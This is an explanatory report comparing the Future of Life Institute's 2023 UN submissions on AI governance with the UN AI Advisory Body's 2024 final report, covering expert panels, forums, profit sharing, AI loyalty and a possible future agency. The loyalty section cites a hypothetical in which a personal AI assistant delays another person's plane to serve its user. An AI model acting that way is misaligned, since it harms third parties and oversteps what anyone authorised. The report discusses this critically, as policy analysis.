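# The Future of Life Institute's input to the UN's Global Digital Compact and High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–2024

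## What did the UN ask for, and what did the Future of Life Institute send?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, above all from artificial intelligence (AI). In the spring of 2023 it sent the United Nations two documents on AI governance as contributions to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres also convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts that included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), three days before member states adopted the Compact. There is no known FLI paper for the advisory body, so any comparison between FLI's ideas and the body's report has to rely on what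 FLI wrote for the Compact.

FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024) gives the institute's mission as steering transformative technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". The institute opposes the development of AI that poses such risks and favours AI that solves real human problems. It lobbies governments, makes grants and runs public campaigns, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. It created the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, an early code of practice for AI research, and supports a treaty on autonomous weapons.

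### FLI's role at the UN before 2023

On its *United Nations* page, FLI calls itself the civil society co-champion for AI under the Secretary-General's digital cooperation roadmap. The title comes from a process that began in 2018, when Secretary-General Guterres convened a 20-person panel, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, to advise on international cooperation over digital technology. The panel reported in June 2019. The UN then set up eight round-table groups to discuss what to do with the recommendations, and chose "champions" to lead each group.

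The annex to the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) lists six champions for AI: the governments of Finland and France, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO, the UN data initiative Global Pulse, the office of Guterres's special adviser Fabrizio Hochschild, and FLI. FLI was the only one that was neither a government nor part of the UN. More than forty other participants, including DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, had the lesser status of "key constituents". FLI was itself a key constituent in the group on digital trust and security.

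In the Roadmap, Guterres named three problems with international work on AI. Developing countries were largely absent from the main forums, more than 160 sets of AI principles had no common platform, and public authorities lacked expertise. He proposed a multi-stakeholder advisory body on AI. FLI writes in *Global AI governance at the UN* that it and the other champions jointly recommended such a body. The three purposes it lists (building capacity, widening representation, and using AI for the UN's development goals) match almost word for word those in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of the plan.

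More than three years passed before Guterres convened the planned body. FLI was still requesting a multi-stakeholder advisory body when it wrote to the UN in March 2023. Under the 2020 Roadmap, the body was to consist of member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups, but the 2023 version consisted of individuals, none of whom represented an employer.

### Two processes, one office

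The office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, ran the consultation for the Compact and later housed the advisory body's secretariat. The two calendars fit together like this:

| Date | Global Digital Compact | Advisory body |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | | Guterres announces the plan in the Roadmap |
| September 2021 | Guterres proposes the Compact | |
| March 2023 | FLI writes its submission | |
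| April 2023 | FLI publishes its 25-organisation consultation; online input closes on 30 April | |
| August–September 2023 | | The UN calls for members and for short papers |
| 26–27 October 2023 | | Launch and first meeting |
| December 2023 | | Interim report |
| Early 2024 | | Public comments on the interim report |
| 19 September 2024 | | Final report |
| 22 September 2024 | Heads of state adopt the Compact | |

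Guterres proposed the Compact in his report *Our Common Agenda*, as the Royal Society (2023), Britain's academy of sciences, explained when it published its own response. Sweden and Rwanda were co-facilitators, according to ECNL's *Global Digital Compact* (2023), a joint submission by two centres for non-profit law. Any person or organisation could send input online. The form covered eight topics, from internet access to data protection, including AI regulation, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. Under each topic, the UN asked for core principles that everyone should follow and "key commitments, pledges, or actions" for particular groups. FLI used those phrases as the headings of its submission.

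Guterres set out his own thinking in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), dated 25 April, five days before the online window closed. FLI's March submission came before the brief. Its consultation document was finished on or after 10 April, the access date given in one of its footnotes.

The UN twice requested written views for the advisory body. The first request, the *Call for Papers on Global AI Governance*, went out before the body had met. It invited papers of about 2,000 words, before 30 September 2023, on any of three themes: the issues that most need global governance, the efforts already under way, and possible models for new institutions. A planning committee would read the papers and use them as background for the members, "with attribution". Authors could send a summary of a longer work with a link to the original. FLI already had a longer work,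 half a year old and partly about institutional models, so a submission would have taken little effort.

The second chance to give input came with the interim report. The UN posted a comment form with a deadline of 31 March 2024, which it later extended. *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* (Saad, 2024) reproduces the form with answers from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The form had boxes for separate parts of the report, each limited to 3,000 characters, and respondents could leave any of them blank.

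The advisory body received more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, according to *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. In its slides, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body counted more than 100 papers as well, and over 2,000 people in its consultations.

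Both processes led up to the Summit of the Future. The Council on Economic Policies' *Governing AI for Humanity*, a blog post on the advisory body's interim report, said that the body's recommendations would go to the summit and form part of the background to negotiations on the Compact. UN News (2024) later reported that the body's work had fed into the Compact. So a proposal that FLI made in March 2023 could have reached the Compact directly, through the consultation, or indirectly, through the advisory body's reports.

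### The advisory body's mandate and members

Guterres announced the body on 26 October 2023, and it met online the next day. The UN's announcement, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body* (2023), lists the body's immediate tasks as building a scientific consensus on risks, helping to use AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and strengthening international cooperation. In it, Guterres spoke of AI undermining trust and threatening democracy, "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", which are largely what FLI's mission is about.

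The UN AI Advisory Body's terms of reference, annexed to its final report, gave it a year to produce two reports. The second could include detailed recommendations on "the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency" for AI. So an agency was an option from the start, though the body did not have to recommend one. It also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect national, regional and industry prerogatives. Donors funded the body outside the UN's regular budget.

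Guterres chose the members from nominations by governments and from a public call. The UN has put the pool at more than 1,800 nominees and, in its *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, at over 2,000 nominations. The terms of reference provided for 38 members and a member secretary, which is presumably why the group's size is given sometimes as 38 and sometimes as 39. The members came from 33 countries. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The group also included an executive each from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, along with ministers, civil servants, academics and campaigners. Gill, to whom FLI had addressed its submission, was also on the membership list.

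### What FLI sent

The Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (March 2023) is an eight-page paper that opens with a letter to Gill. The contact was Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, FLI's UN representative and AI policy researcher. FLI addressed only one of the consultation's topics, AI. It proposed four principles and seven commitments, including a panel of experts and a forum open to every country.

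The other document is the Future of Life Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact*, published in April 2023. It came out of an exercise with 41 people from 25 organisations, including FLI, which hoped the envoy's office would take up the results. The participants came from research groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, think tanks such as Brookings and Carnegie, the OECD, and DeepMind. Seven of the 41 were from the Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial.

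FLI ran the exercise in three rounds during March 2023:

1. Participants answered a survey with six questions. Two copied the Compact's own prompts, and the other four concerned the UN's role and the participants' knowledge of the process. This produced 224 ideas.
2. FLI sorted the answers to the first two questions into groups and put them on an online platform, where participants cast 458 votes and left 56 comments.
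3. FLI presented the results in a one-hour video call and took further reactions.

FLI staff then condensed the favourites into prose, which they described as packaging the ideas concisely while staying true to what participants had sent in. Several entries in the annexes, including one on identifying risks and one on funding for AI safety research, repeat FLI's March submission nearly word for word. Some of the agreement between the two documents is therefore FLI repeating its own views, although other participants did vote on the entries. The annexes do not show who proposed what, because participants could contribute anonymously.

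The consultation also showed that the UN's outreach had not reached many of the AI governance specialists who took part. Of 34 responses, 52.9 per cent came from people who had not known about the Compact process, and the same share did not plan to send the UN a submission of their own. (FLI presents the first figure as a share of institutions, but with 34 responses from 25 organisations it must be a share of individuals.) On the final call, several participants gave reasons for not making a submission: they had no staff to spare, could not tell what effect it would have, and did not know which of the UN's many AI initiatives deserved the effort. FLI suggested that the UN appoint "ambassadors" for particular themes or regions to raise awareness.

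Both FLI documents refer to two institutions that come up throughout the debate on AI governance. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments. Its reports set out what scientists know about the climate, how sure they are and where they disagree. Governments then negotiate policy at the UN's climate conferences, and the IPCC cannot order anyone to cut emissions. The UN AI Advisory Body later praised it for giving negotiators a common base of knowledge, which makes it easier to cooperate.

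The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much stronger powers than the IPCC. States get help with using nuclear technology for energy, farming and medicine, and in return they guarantee not to turn it into weapons. The agency checks those guarantees through inspections and monitoring. By the advisory body's count, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, and a state that breaks its commitments risks action by the UN Security Council. FLI asked for an IPCC for AI straight away and raised a body like the IAEA as a possible later step.

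### The missing paper

FLI wrote both documents more than six months before the advisory body existed. Searches of the web and of the likeliest sources have found no FLI response to the September 2023 call for papers or the 2024 comment round. FLI's page about its UN work mentions only the two contributions to the Compact, though FLI evidently wrote the page before the 2024 summit. Its newsletter *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*, from around the start of November 2023, reported the launch of the advisory body and linked to FLI's recommendations for the British government's AI Safety Summit, but did not mention a paper for the advisory body. The policy section of FLI's 2024 annual report covers its recommendations for the AI summit in Seoul and its work on autonomous weapons, but does not mention such a paper either.

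FLI's name is also absent from the annexes in which the UN AI Advisory Body listed its consultation meetings and expert "deep dives". This is limited evidence that FLI sent nothing, because the annexes do not cover people who sent written comments. FLI could have filled in the comment form without telling anyone, but it publicised its advice to the British and Korean summits in the same months and would probably have publicised this too. It is more likely that FLI put its effort into those summits and into legislation in Europe and the United States. It returned to the UN later with its *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which it wrote for government delegations.

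FLI's papers could also have reached the advisory body through the envoy's office, which had received them and supplied the body's secretariat. Staff there may have had the papers on file, but there is no evidence that anyone passed them on.

### Jaan Tallinn's seat

FLI had a personal link to the advisory body through Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who was a founding engineer of Skype. According to his FLI biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, he co-founded the institute and sits on its board. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and had earlier served on the European Commission's expert group on AI.

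The official list, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), identifies Tallinn only as co-founder of the Cambridge centre. FLI announced his appointment in its newsletter and described him as its board member and co-founder. Both descriptions are accurate, but he represented neither organization, since all members served in a personal capacity. The final report was a majority consensus, and the UN AI Advisory Body stated that it did not expect any member to endorse every point. Tallinn's name in the annex therefore does not prove that he backed a particular recommendation, let alone that FLI did.

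## What did the institute recommend?

FLI built its March 2023 submission on four principles and attached seven commitments to them:

| Principle | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and mitigation | Put AI safety research ahead of rapid, uncontrolled deployment; run a system for managing risks |
| Technological partnership | Create a UN forum open to every state; create a panel of AI experts |
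| Shared benefit and prosperity | Publish UN challenges for AI companies; assess ways of sharing AI profits with developing countries |
| Loyalty | Recognise loyalty as part of what makes an AI system trustworthy |

The Future of Life Institute justified most of these recommendations by citing the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which set 2030 targets in areas such as poverty, health and education. It hardly mentioned extreme risk, its usual subject.

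### Safety research and risk management

FLI borrowed a definition of AI safety as research into "techniques for building AI that is beneficial for humans". It argued that society spends far more on bringing AI products to market than on this research, and so gives up long-term stability for short-term gain. FLI recommended that funders reconsider this balance and fund some of the research outside the few countries where most of it takes place, because researchers elsewhere might tackle problems that the leading centres neglect. It did not specify an amount or share of spending, so a funder could accept the commitment without changing its budget.

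To manage risk, FLI recommended that AI laboratories secure their infrastructure against leaks of data or AI systems, much as biosafety levels require laboratories to contain pathogens. It also wanted whistleblower programmes and checks on how a system might harm people in different countries and cultures.

FLI left open whether governments should make any of this compulsory. It cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as an example of binding law, which companies must obey to sell their systems, and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST as an example of a voluntary scheme. FLI insisted on binding rules only for autonomous weapons, where it wanted a treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. By its count, more than 80 countries supported such a treaty at the time.

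### A forum for every state

FLI called its proposed forum a "multi-stakeholder advisory body", a name it took from the UN's 2020 Roadmap. The name is misleading because FLI described something closer to an assembly, where every member state could take part and raise any question about AI governance. FLI did not explain whom the body would advise. The advisory body that Guterres convened in October 2023 was not an open forum of this kind.

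FLI's argument for the forum was that existing ones exclude some countries and subjects. Its example was the discussion of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023, 67 UN member states were not parties to the convention and so were not part of those talks. The convention's remit also excluded important subjects, including non-military uses of autonomous weapons, their use by armed groups, arms races, and autonomy in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. FLI thought that countries with no AI industry should be included because AI would affect them too. They could also use the forum to learn from governments with more experience of regulating AI.

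Later events in the weapons talks support this argument only in part. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the convention's 128 countries would keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Those countries already had seats, so a wider forum would have given dozens of other states a voice without removing the arms producers' objections. FLI did not specify in its submission how its forum would settle disagreements or whether it would make decisions.

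### A panel of experts, and perhaps an agency

FLI proposed a High-Level Panel of AI Experts, "much like" the IPCC. It argued that companies and governments were each working out for themselves how to limit the risks of AI, and that they kept many of the lessons secret, or shared them selectively, to protect a competitive advantage. FLI thought this "market of ideas" lacked a credible body that could assess the main problems and state a consensus. It considered the UN the best host for the panel because of the UN's credibility and experience.

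The comparison with the IPCC is loose, because FLI's panel would issue recommendations, which the IPCC does not, and would have less published research to work from. FLI complained that AI companies keep their most useful lessons secret, but it did not propose giving the panel any power to demand information. It also did not specify the panel's size, who would appoint the members or how often they would report.

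FLI mentioned the IAEA in only one sentence. It suggested that if the panel improved coordination between countries, "future efforts" could try to design an agency with a similar mission, so that the UN could act on AI safety as well as study it. FLI did not explain what the agency would inspect or what would happen to a state that refused. It called for an international agency more directly in later years, but in March 2023 it treated one as a distant possibility that depended on the success of the panel, a much milder proposal.

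### Sharing the benefits

FLI thought many AI companies might be willing to help with the Sustainable Development Goals but had no time to find out what the UN needed. It recommended a permanent list of problems, written by experts, that any company could try to solve. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, already ran something similar called AI for Good. FLI wanted to extend the idea to all 17 goals and appoint outside champions to promote it.

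In its other proposal, FLI asked the UN to assess how profits shared by AI companies could be used for development. It expected some companies to share their profits voluntarily as a "social dividend". Its main example was the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by a firm to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The firm signs long before it has a serious prospect of such profits, when the promise costs it little.

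O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, defined a windfall relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. This stops general economic growth from turning an ordinary profit into a windfall. They sketched a scale that works like income tax, with a separate rate for each band of profit:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band the firm gives away |
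|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The lowest band ends at 0.1 per cent of $268 trillion, which is $268 billion, and the firm owes nothing on that. The next band ends at $2.68 trillion, so the firm owes 1 per cent of the $2.412 trillion in that band, or $24.12 billion. It owes 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

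No company has come close to that. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of gross world product, and O’Keefe and colleagues found only one existing firm, the oil company Saudi Aramco, above the 0.1 per cent line. This is also why signing looks cheap. In an earlier conference paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, took a firm with a 1 per cent chance of reaching the profits in this example by 2060 and paying the same sum every year afterwards. They put the expected cost in present value at about $650 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. (At the 10 per cent discount rate they name, the figure comes out nearer $1 billion.)

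O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxing windfall profits might be better overall than the clause. But they argued that a firm can sign a promise without waiting for a political majority, and that the money could cross borders, which tax revenue mostly does not. The second advantage is the relevant one for the UN. They were less confident about preventing evasion, because careful drafting could close some loopholes but the clause alone could not stop a firm determined to break its word.

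In its submission, FLI did not mention its connection to the idea. One of its grants had helped pay for the 2020 report, which also thanks FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre for his help.

### Loyalty

FLI defined an AI system as loyal to a person to the extent that it successfully serves or adopts that person's goals and interests. In FLI's main example, a system that assists a doctor should suggest what is best for the patient, even if the hospital or the insurance company would gain from something else. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers may already have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the people they serve first, and FLI thought the software they use should meet the same standard. It also wanted more openness in products with no such duty, such as a virtual assistant whose developer takes money from a third party to slant the answers.

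FLI was mainly worried about hidden conflicts of interest, where a system appears to work for the user but puts someone else first. It accepted that loyalty comes in degrees and that a system can serve several parties, as long as users can tell whose interests it serves.

Aguirre had helped to develop this idea too. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) wanted designers to remove clear conflicts of interest and tell users plainly about any that remained. They did not think disclosure alone was enough, because companies would either bury the notices in terms of use that nobody reads or show so many that people dismissed them without looking.

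An AI system that serves one person loyally can harm others. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a man accidentally arranges separate dinners with his wife and the secretary-general for the same evening, and his AI assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect the man's own values and manners, and so would consider other people as he would, within some hard ethical limits. They concede that this doesn't address users who want to cause harm. FLI's principle has the same weakness, because it puts the user's interests "first and foremost", and the submission mentions only as a possibility that a loyal system might also follow rules such as human rights law.

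*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) cites the loyalty paper but places the duty on the developer, who controls how an assistant is trained and updated and what it remembers. Lange argues that a developer in such a relationship breaches its duty when its interest in keeping people engaged shapes the product at their expense, even if no one is harmed. This is more practical than FLI's version because an outside reviewer can examine a company's records and decisions more easily than an AI system's goals.

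### No pause, licences or computing limits

On 22 March 2023 FLI published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which made the institute far better known than anything it sent to the UN did. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of large concentrations of computing power.

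In its UN submission, FLI did not ask for a pause, licences or limits on computing power. It also did not single out frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) or mention human extinction. Its proposals apply to all kinds of AI and affect frontier models only indirectly, through safety research, laboratory security, the Windfall Clause and the possible agency. The clearest overlaps with the letter are the request for safety research funding and the inclusion of "loyal" among the qualities that FLI wanted AI developers to aim for.

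Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made much tougher proposals in *Policymaking in the Pause*, dated 12 April 2023. It asked governments to require independent audits and certification before companies could deploy high-risk systems, which amounts to a licence. It also asked them to make access to large amounts of AI computing power conditional on a risk assessment.

FLI gave no reason for the difference. Timing may explain some of it. The latest date in the submission's footnotes is 10 March, so FLI may have finished it before the letter. The different audiences are probably a better explanation. FLI's letter was aimed at the few companies able to train such models, while the Compact needed the agreement of nearly 200 governments, and the UN had no authority over AI laboratories.

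FLI's own publicity also shows that it cared more about the pause letter than about its UN submission. Its newsletter of 31 March, Akhil's *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (2023), led with the letter, and the next issue, Jones's *Don't Look Up!* (2023), covered the letter's impact and the April policy brief. Neither mentioned the UN submission. By the autumn FLI was willing to mention its UN role and the pause together, introducing itself to the British government in *FLI Recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* as the UN's civil society champion for AI and then recalling its demand for a pause. The pause "never materialized", as FLI acknowledged in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*.

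### What the 25 organisations wanted

The Future of Life Institute's consultation produced a broader, and in places stricter, list of proposals than the institute's own submission. Participants proposed 93 principles and 63 commitments, and cast only about three votes per idea on average. The institute did not publish the votes for individual ideas, so readers can't tell how popular any of them was.

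FLI condensed the principles into five: reducing risks throughout a system's life, transparency, accountability, fairness and shared prosperity. Loyalty is missing, even from the annexes that list the favourite ideas. The main requests to the UN were to:

- bring all countries together to discuss any AI issue;
- create a body similar to the IPCC;
- include AI in the UN's assessments of individual countries, and build a database of AI accidents;
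- measure the effects of AI systems and publish the results;
- seek agreement on military AI, including how to report incidents and prevent escalation, and consider a ban on non-human control of nuclear launches.

The idea of an IAEA for AI appears only in a footnote, which cites others' proposals and says such a body could "in theory" have enforcement powers. FLI's paragraph on the expert panel appears in an annex without its sentence about the IAEA. FLI's new forum and the Windfall Clause also appear only in the annexes. In the main text, participants urged the UN to use its existing convening power.

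However, the consultation went further on advanced AI than FLI's own submission did. Participants wanted developers to let outsiders inspect their most advanced systems before release without risking prosecution. One entry in the annexes proposes international monitoring of "potentially risky models", which could include measuring what the most capable systems can do and requiring developers to report audit results to policymakers. Another calls for safety rules during research and development. These ideas are closer to the pause letter's concerns than most of what FLI sent to the UN in its own name.

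FLI also asked what the UN should avoid. Participants warned against new principles or frameworks without incentives to follow them, because companies and others could use them to "ethics-wash" their work. The consultation still added five principles to the hundreds of existing sets, because they were requested on the Compact's form. Some participants doubted that states with conflicting interests could ever agree on rules that put democracy and human rights first. Participants nevertheless regarded bringing countries together as the UN's greatest strength.

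## How do its recommendations compare with the "Governing AI for Humanity" report?

The UN AI Advisory Body recommended the two institutions FLI had requested in March 2023, a panel of experts and a forum for discussion between countries. It also backed a treaty on autonomous weapons. It only partly met most of FLI's other requests, and it did not adopt its proposals on loyalty or the Windfall Clause. Neither the body nor FLI wanted an agency like the IAEA immediately, but they set different conditions for creating one. These matches are weak evidence that FLI influenced the body, because most of the shared ideas had other sources.

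### Three gaps and seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body criticized the many existing principles and declarations on AI for leaving out most countries, fitting together badly and rarely leading to action.

To measure representation, the body counted the governments that had joined each of seven international initiatives from outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles of 2019 and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 had joined none. They included 48 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, but none of the 29 in the UN's Western group. The body also stressed that only seven countries had joined all seven. That figure means little, because one initiative was a statement by ministers of the G7, which has only seven member countries. The figure of 118 is more meaningful, although it depends on leaving out the UN's own agreements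 on AI.

The UN's own work was poorly coordinated too. UN agencies and related organisations had produced 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Another 23 binding agreements on other subjects might apply to AI, but would need interpretation. Many countries also lacked the money, skills and computing power to implement what they had agreed. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country.

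The body made seven recommendations:

1. A scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts, who would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged.
2. A policy dialogue, held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, where governments, companies and civil society groups would compare their approaches and could share information about serious AI incidents.
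3. A standards exchange to keep a register of definitions and technical standards for AI. The number of standards from the main international bodies had grown from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024.
4. A network of training centres that would give researchers, officials and social entrepreneurs access to expertise, computing power and data.
5. A global fund to help countries that could not afford these things.
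6. A data framework, with common principles and model contracts for the data that developers use to train AI.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

None of these was settled in December 2023. In its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body still referred to "an institution or a network of institutions" and promised to develop its preliminary recommendations by August 2024. It offered five guiding principles and a list of functions, ranked from the softest (watching for new developments and building scientific consensus) to the hardest (making states comply with rules). By the final report, the body had chosen a network. Comments on the interim report probably influenced the data framework, since many respondents wanted more on data governance. Respondents were divided over enforcement. Some asked for a new entity with "muscle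 and teeth", but the body concluded from the feedback that states would have to agree on treaty obligations first.

### FLI's requests one by one

| FLI's request | Closest proposal in the final report | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of AI experts, like the IPCC | Scientific panel | Close |
| UN forum open to every state | Policy dialogue | Close |
| Risk management by everyone who builds or uses AI | Standards exchange | Partial: no one has to follow the standards |
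| Ways of sharing AI profits with developing countries | Global fund | Partial: contributions are not tied to profits |
| UN challenges for AI companies | Panel's quarterly digests; AI office's list of investment priorities | Partial |
| More money for AI safety research | Some safety tools from the fund | Weak |
| Loyalty | None | None |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Support in a text box on security | Close, but outside the seven recommendations |
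| Possible later agency, like the IAEA | Discussion of a future agency | Close on timing, different on conditions |

FLI and the UN AI Advisory Body both proposed expert panels because they thought that AI companies knew far more than governments did, and that a trusted group of experts could narrow the difference. The body added that the cost of computing power had helped to shift basic research into private companies, where financial interests might distort it. It also specified, as FLI had not, that experts would serve as volunteers for an initial period of three to five years, some nominated by governments and others by themselves. The main difference is that FLI wanted its panel to recommend solutions, while the body's panel would mostly report evidence, though it could also point out gaps in governance. Neither panel could make a company hand over information.

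FLI wanted everyone to have a seat in the forum, whereas the UN AI Advisory Body suggested that governments could meet as a full assembly, as a smaller group that rotated between regions, or in a mixture of the two. FLI also wanted the forum to cover any subject, including military AI. The Advisory Body allowed for a broad agenda and thought the UN's disarmament office could contribute, but it wanted the AI office that would support the forum to concentrate on civilian uses. It rejected global governance of every aspect of AI as "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests differ too much.

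FLI asked for risk management systems, but the standards exchange would only list standards, debate them and look for gaps. The body came closer to FLI's request in its first-year tasks for the AI office, which made risk thresholds and safety frameworks an early priority for the policy dialogue. It also complained that compliance "often rests on voluntarism" and called for binding norms for developers, but none of its seven recommendations would bind developers.

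The global fund and the Windfall Clause would both send money to poorer countries. The fund would take contributions from governments and companies, including free computing time and data, and spend them on helping countries use and build AI, whereas FLI wanted AI profits to pay for development in general. The UN AI Advisory Body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, while the hypothetical firm in the Windfall Clause example above would owe about $488 billion.

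Such a windfall may never come, and the body's own figures give little reason to expect companies to be generous in the meantime. The UN's existing joint fund for the Sustainable Development Goals had paid out $223 million since 2017. Companies had contributed $83,155 to it in that time, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024.

FLI's idea of publishing challenges for AI companies has two partial counterparts in the report. The scientific panel's digests would describe areas, especially neglected ones, where AI could help with the development goals. The AI office would publish an annual list of priority investments, intended for outside investors as well as the fund. That list is closer to FLI's idea because a company could use it to choose a project.

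The body wanted the fund to support testing tools and safety "solutions", and it hoped the panel would encourage more research in public institutions around the world. This partly meets FLI's wish to spread safety research beyond a few countries. But the body did not ask anyone to rebalance spending between AI products and safety research, which was FLI's main point about funding.

"Governing AI for Humanity" does not address loyalty, FLI's question of whose interests a personal AI system should put first, although the UN AI Advisory Body did discuss such systems. Some members thought that AI trained on one person's data, and acting as that person's main go-between with the world, could be a turning point for human beings. They worried about addiction, isolation and the loss of human agency, and the body urged developers to leave out addictive personalised features.

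On autonomous weapons, the body agreed with FLI more strongly than its seven recommendations suggest. It counted 120 states in favour of a treaty, up from the just over 80 that FLI had counted eighteen months earlier. It urged governments to act on a call by Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross to finish negotiations by 2026. It opposed automating decisions to kill and wanted clear red lines, including one against relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. Like FLI, it wanted binding limits, but it did not specify which weapons a treaty should ban and which it should regulate.

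### Why the body did not recommend an agency

The UN AI Advisory Body decided not to recommend a new international agency "currently". Its consultations had not produced a convincing case for an organisation with powers to monitor and enforce, and member states had shown little appetite for an expensive one. The body also wanted to propose things that the UN could realistically achieve within a year. There was a legal obstacle too, since states had not yet agreed to any treaty obligations for inspectors to check.

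The body also doubted that the IAEA, FLI's only model, would work for AI. Making nuclear energy requires particular materials and well-known processes, and states control much of what is needed, whereas AI has a vast range of uses and companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. Inspectors can count the fuel rods at a reactor, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, while turning AI into a weapon may be neither expensive nor hard to conceal.

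The Advisory Body also drew partial lessons from other institutions. The UN's civil aviation agency sets safety standards that national regulators apply, and airlines that fall short can lose access to foreign markets. But regulators can easily tell civilian aircraft from military ones, while civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are much harder to separate. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its members review each other's performance, and poor reviews damage a country's reputation. The Advisory Body saw this as evidence that standards can have some force without an agency like the IAEA.

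It would reconsider if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The UN AI Advisory Body suggested three possible thresholds:

- the prospect of someone developing AI that nobody can control or contain;
- the deployment of AI systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, which the body did not see in the systems of 2024.

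An agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, check that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. It could also promote peaceful uses of AI. If the standards exchange had led to formal safety standards by then, the agency could base its checks on them.

The body recognised that governments may respond too late if they wait for a threat to appear. It therefore proposed a "watching brief", in which the scientific panel would commission research on the question and governments would use the policy dialogue to share information about incidents. This is a weak safeguard, because the body did not define the measurements that would show when AI had crossed a threshold and gave nobody the authority to declare that it had. The research would appear in the panel's quarterly digests, which the body had elsewhere reserved for uses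 of AI in development. Member states would still decide whether to start work on an agency.

FLI and the Advisory Body both proposed a panel first and perhaps an agency later, but they disagreed about what should prompt the move to an agency. FLI's condition was the panel's success, and the Advisory Body's was growing danger. Growing danger is the better reason for having inspectors, because a serious risk needs monitoring whether or not a panel has done well. FLI's condition takes better account of politics, since states that cannot agree on a scientific report are unlikely to let inspectors in. Both plans would fare worst if danger increased suddenly while relations between the leading states were poor.

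### Extreme risks and loss of control

The UN AI Advisory Body was more explicit about extreme risks than FLI had been in its UN submission. It mentioned people who feared human extinction, and cited a public statement on that risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It also wrote that nobody understood AI well enough to control its outputs fully or predict how it would develop. In a footnote, it suggested that governments and others could debate a ban on developing uncontrollable AI. Like FLI, it compared AI with biology, citing the 1975 limits on gene-splicing, which effectively prohibited some experiments that scientists could not be sure of containing.

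These passages had little effect on the recommendations. The body said it did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks. The scientific panel and the policy dialogue could both address loss of control, but neither is specifically assigned to do so.

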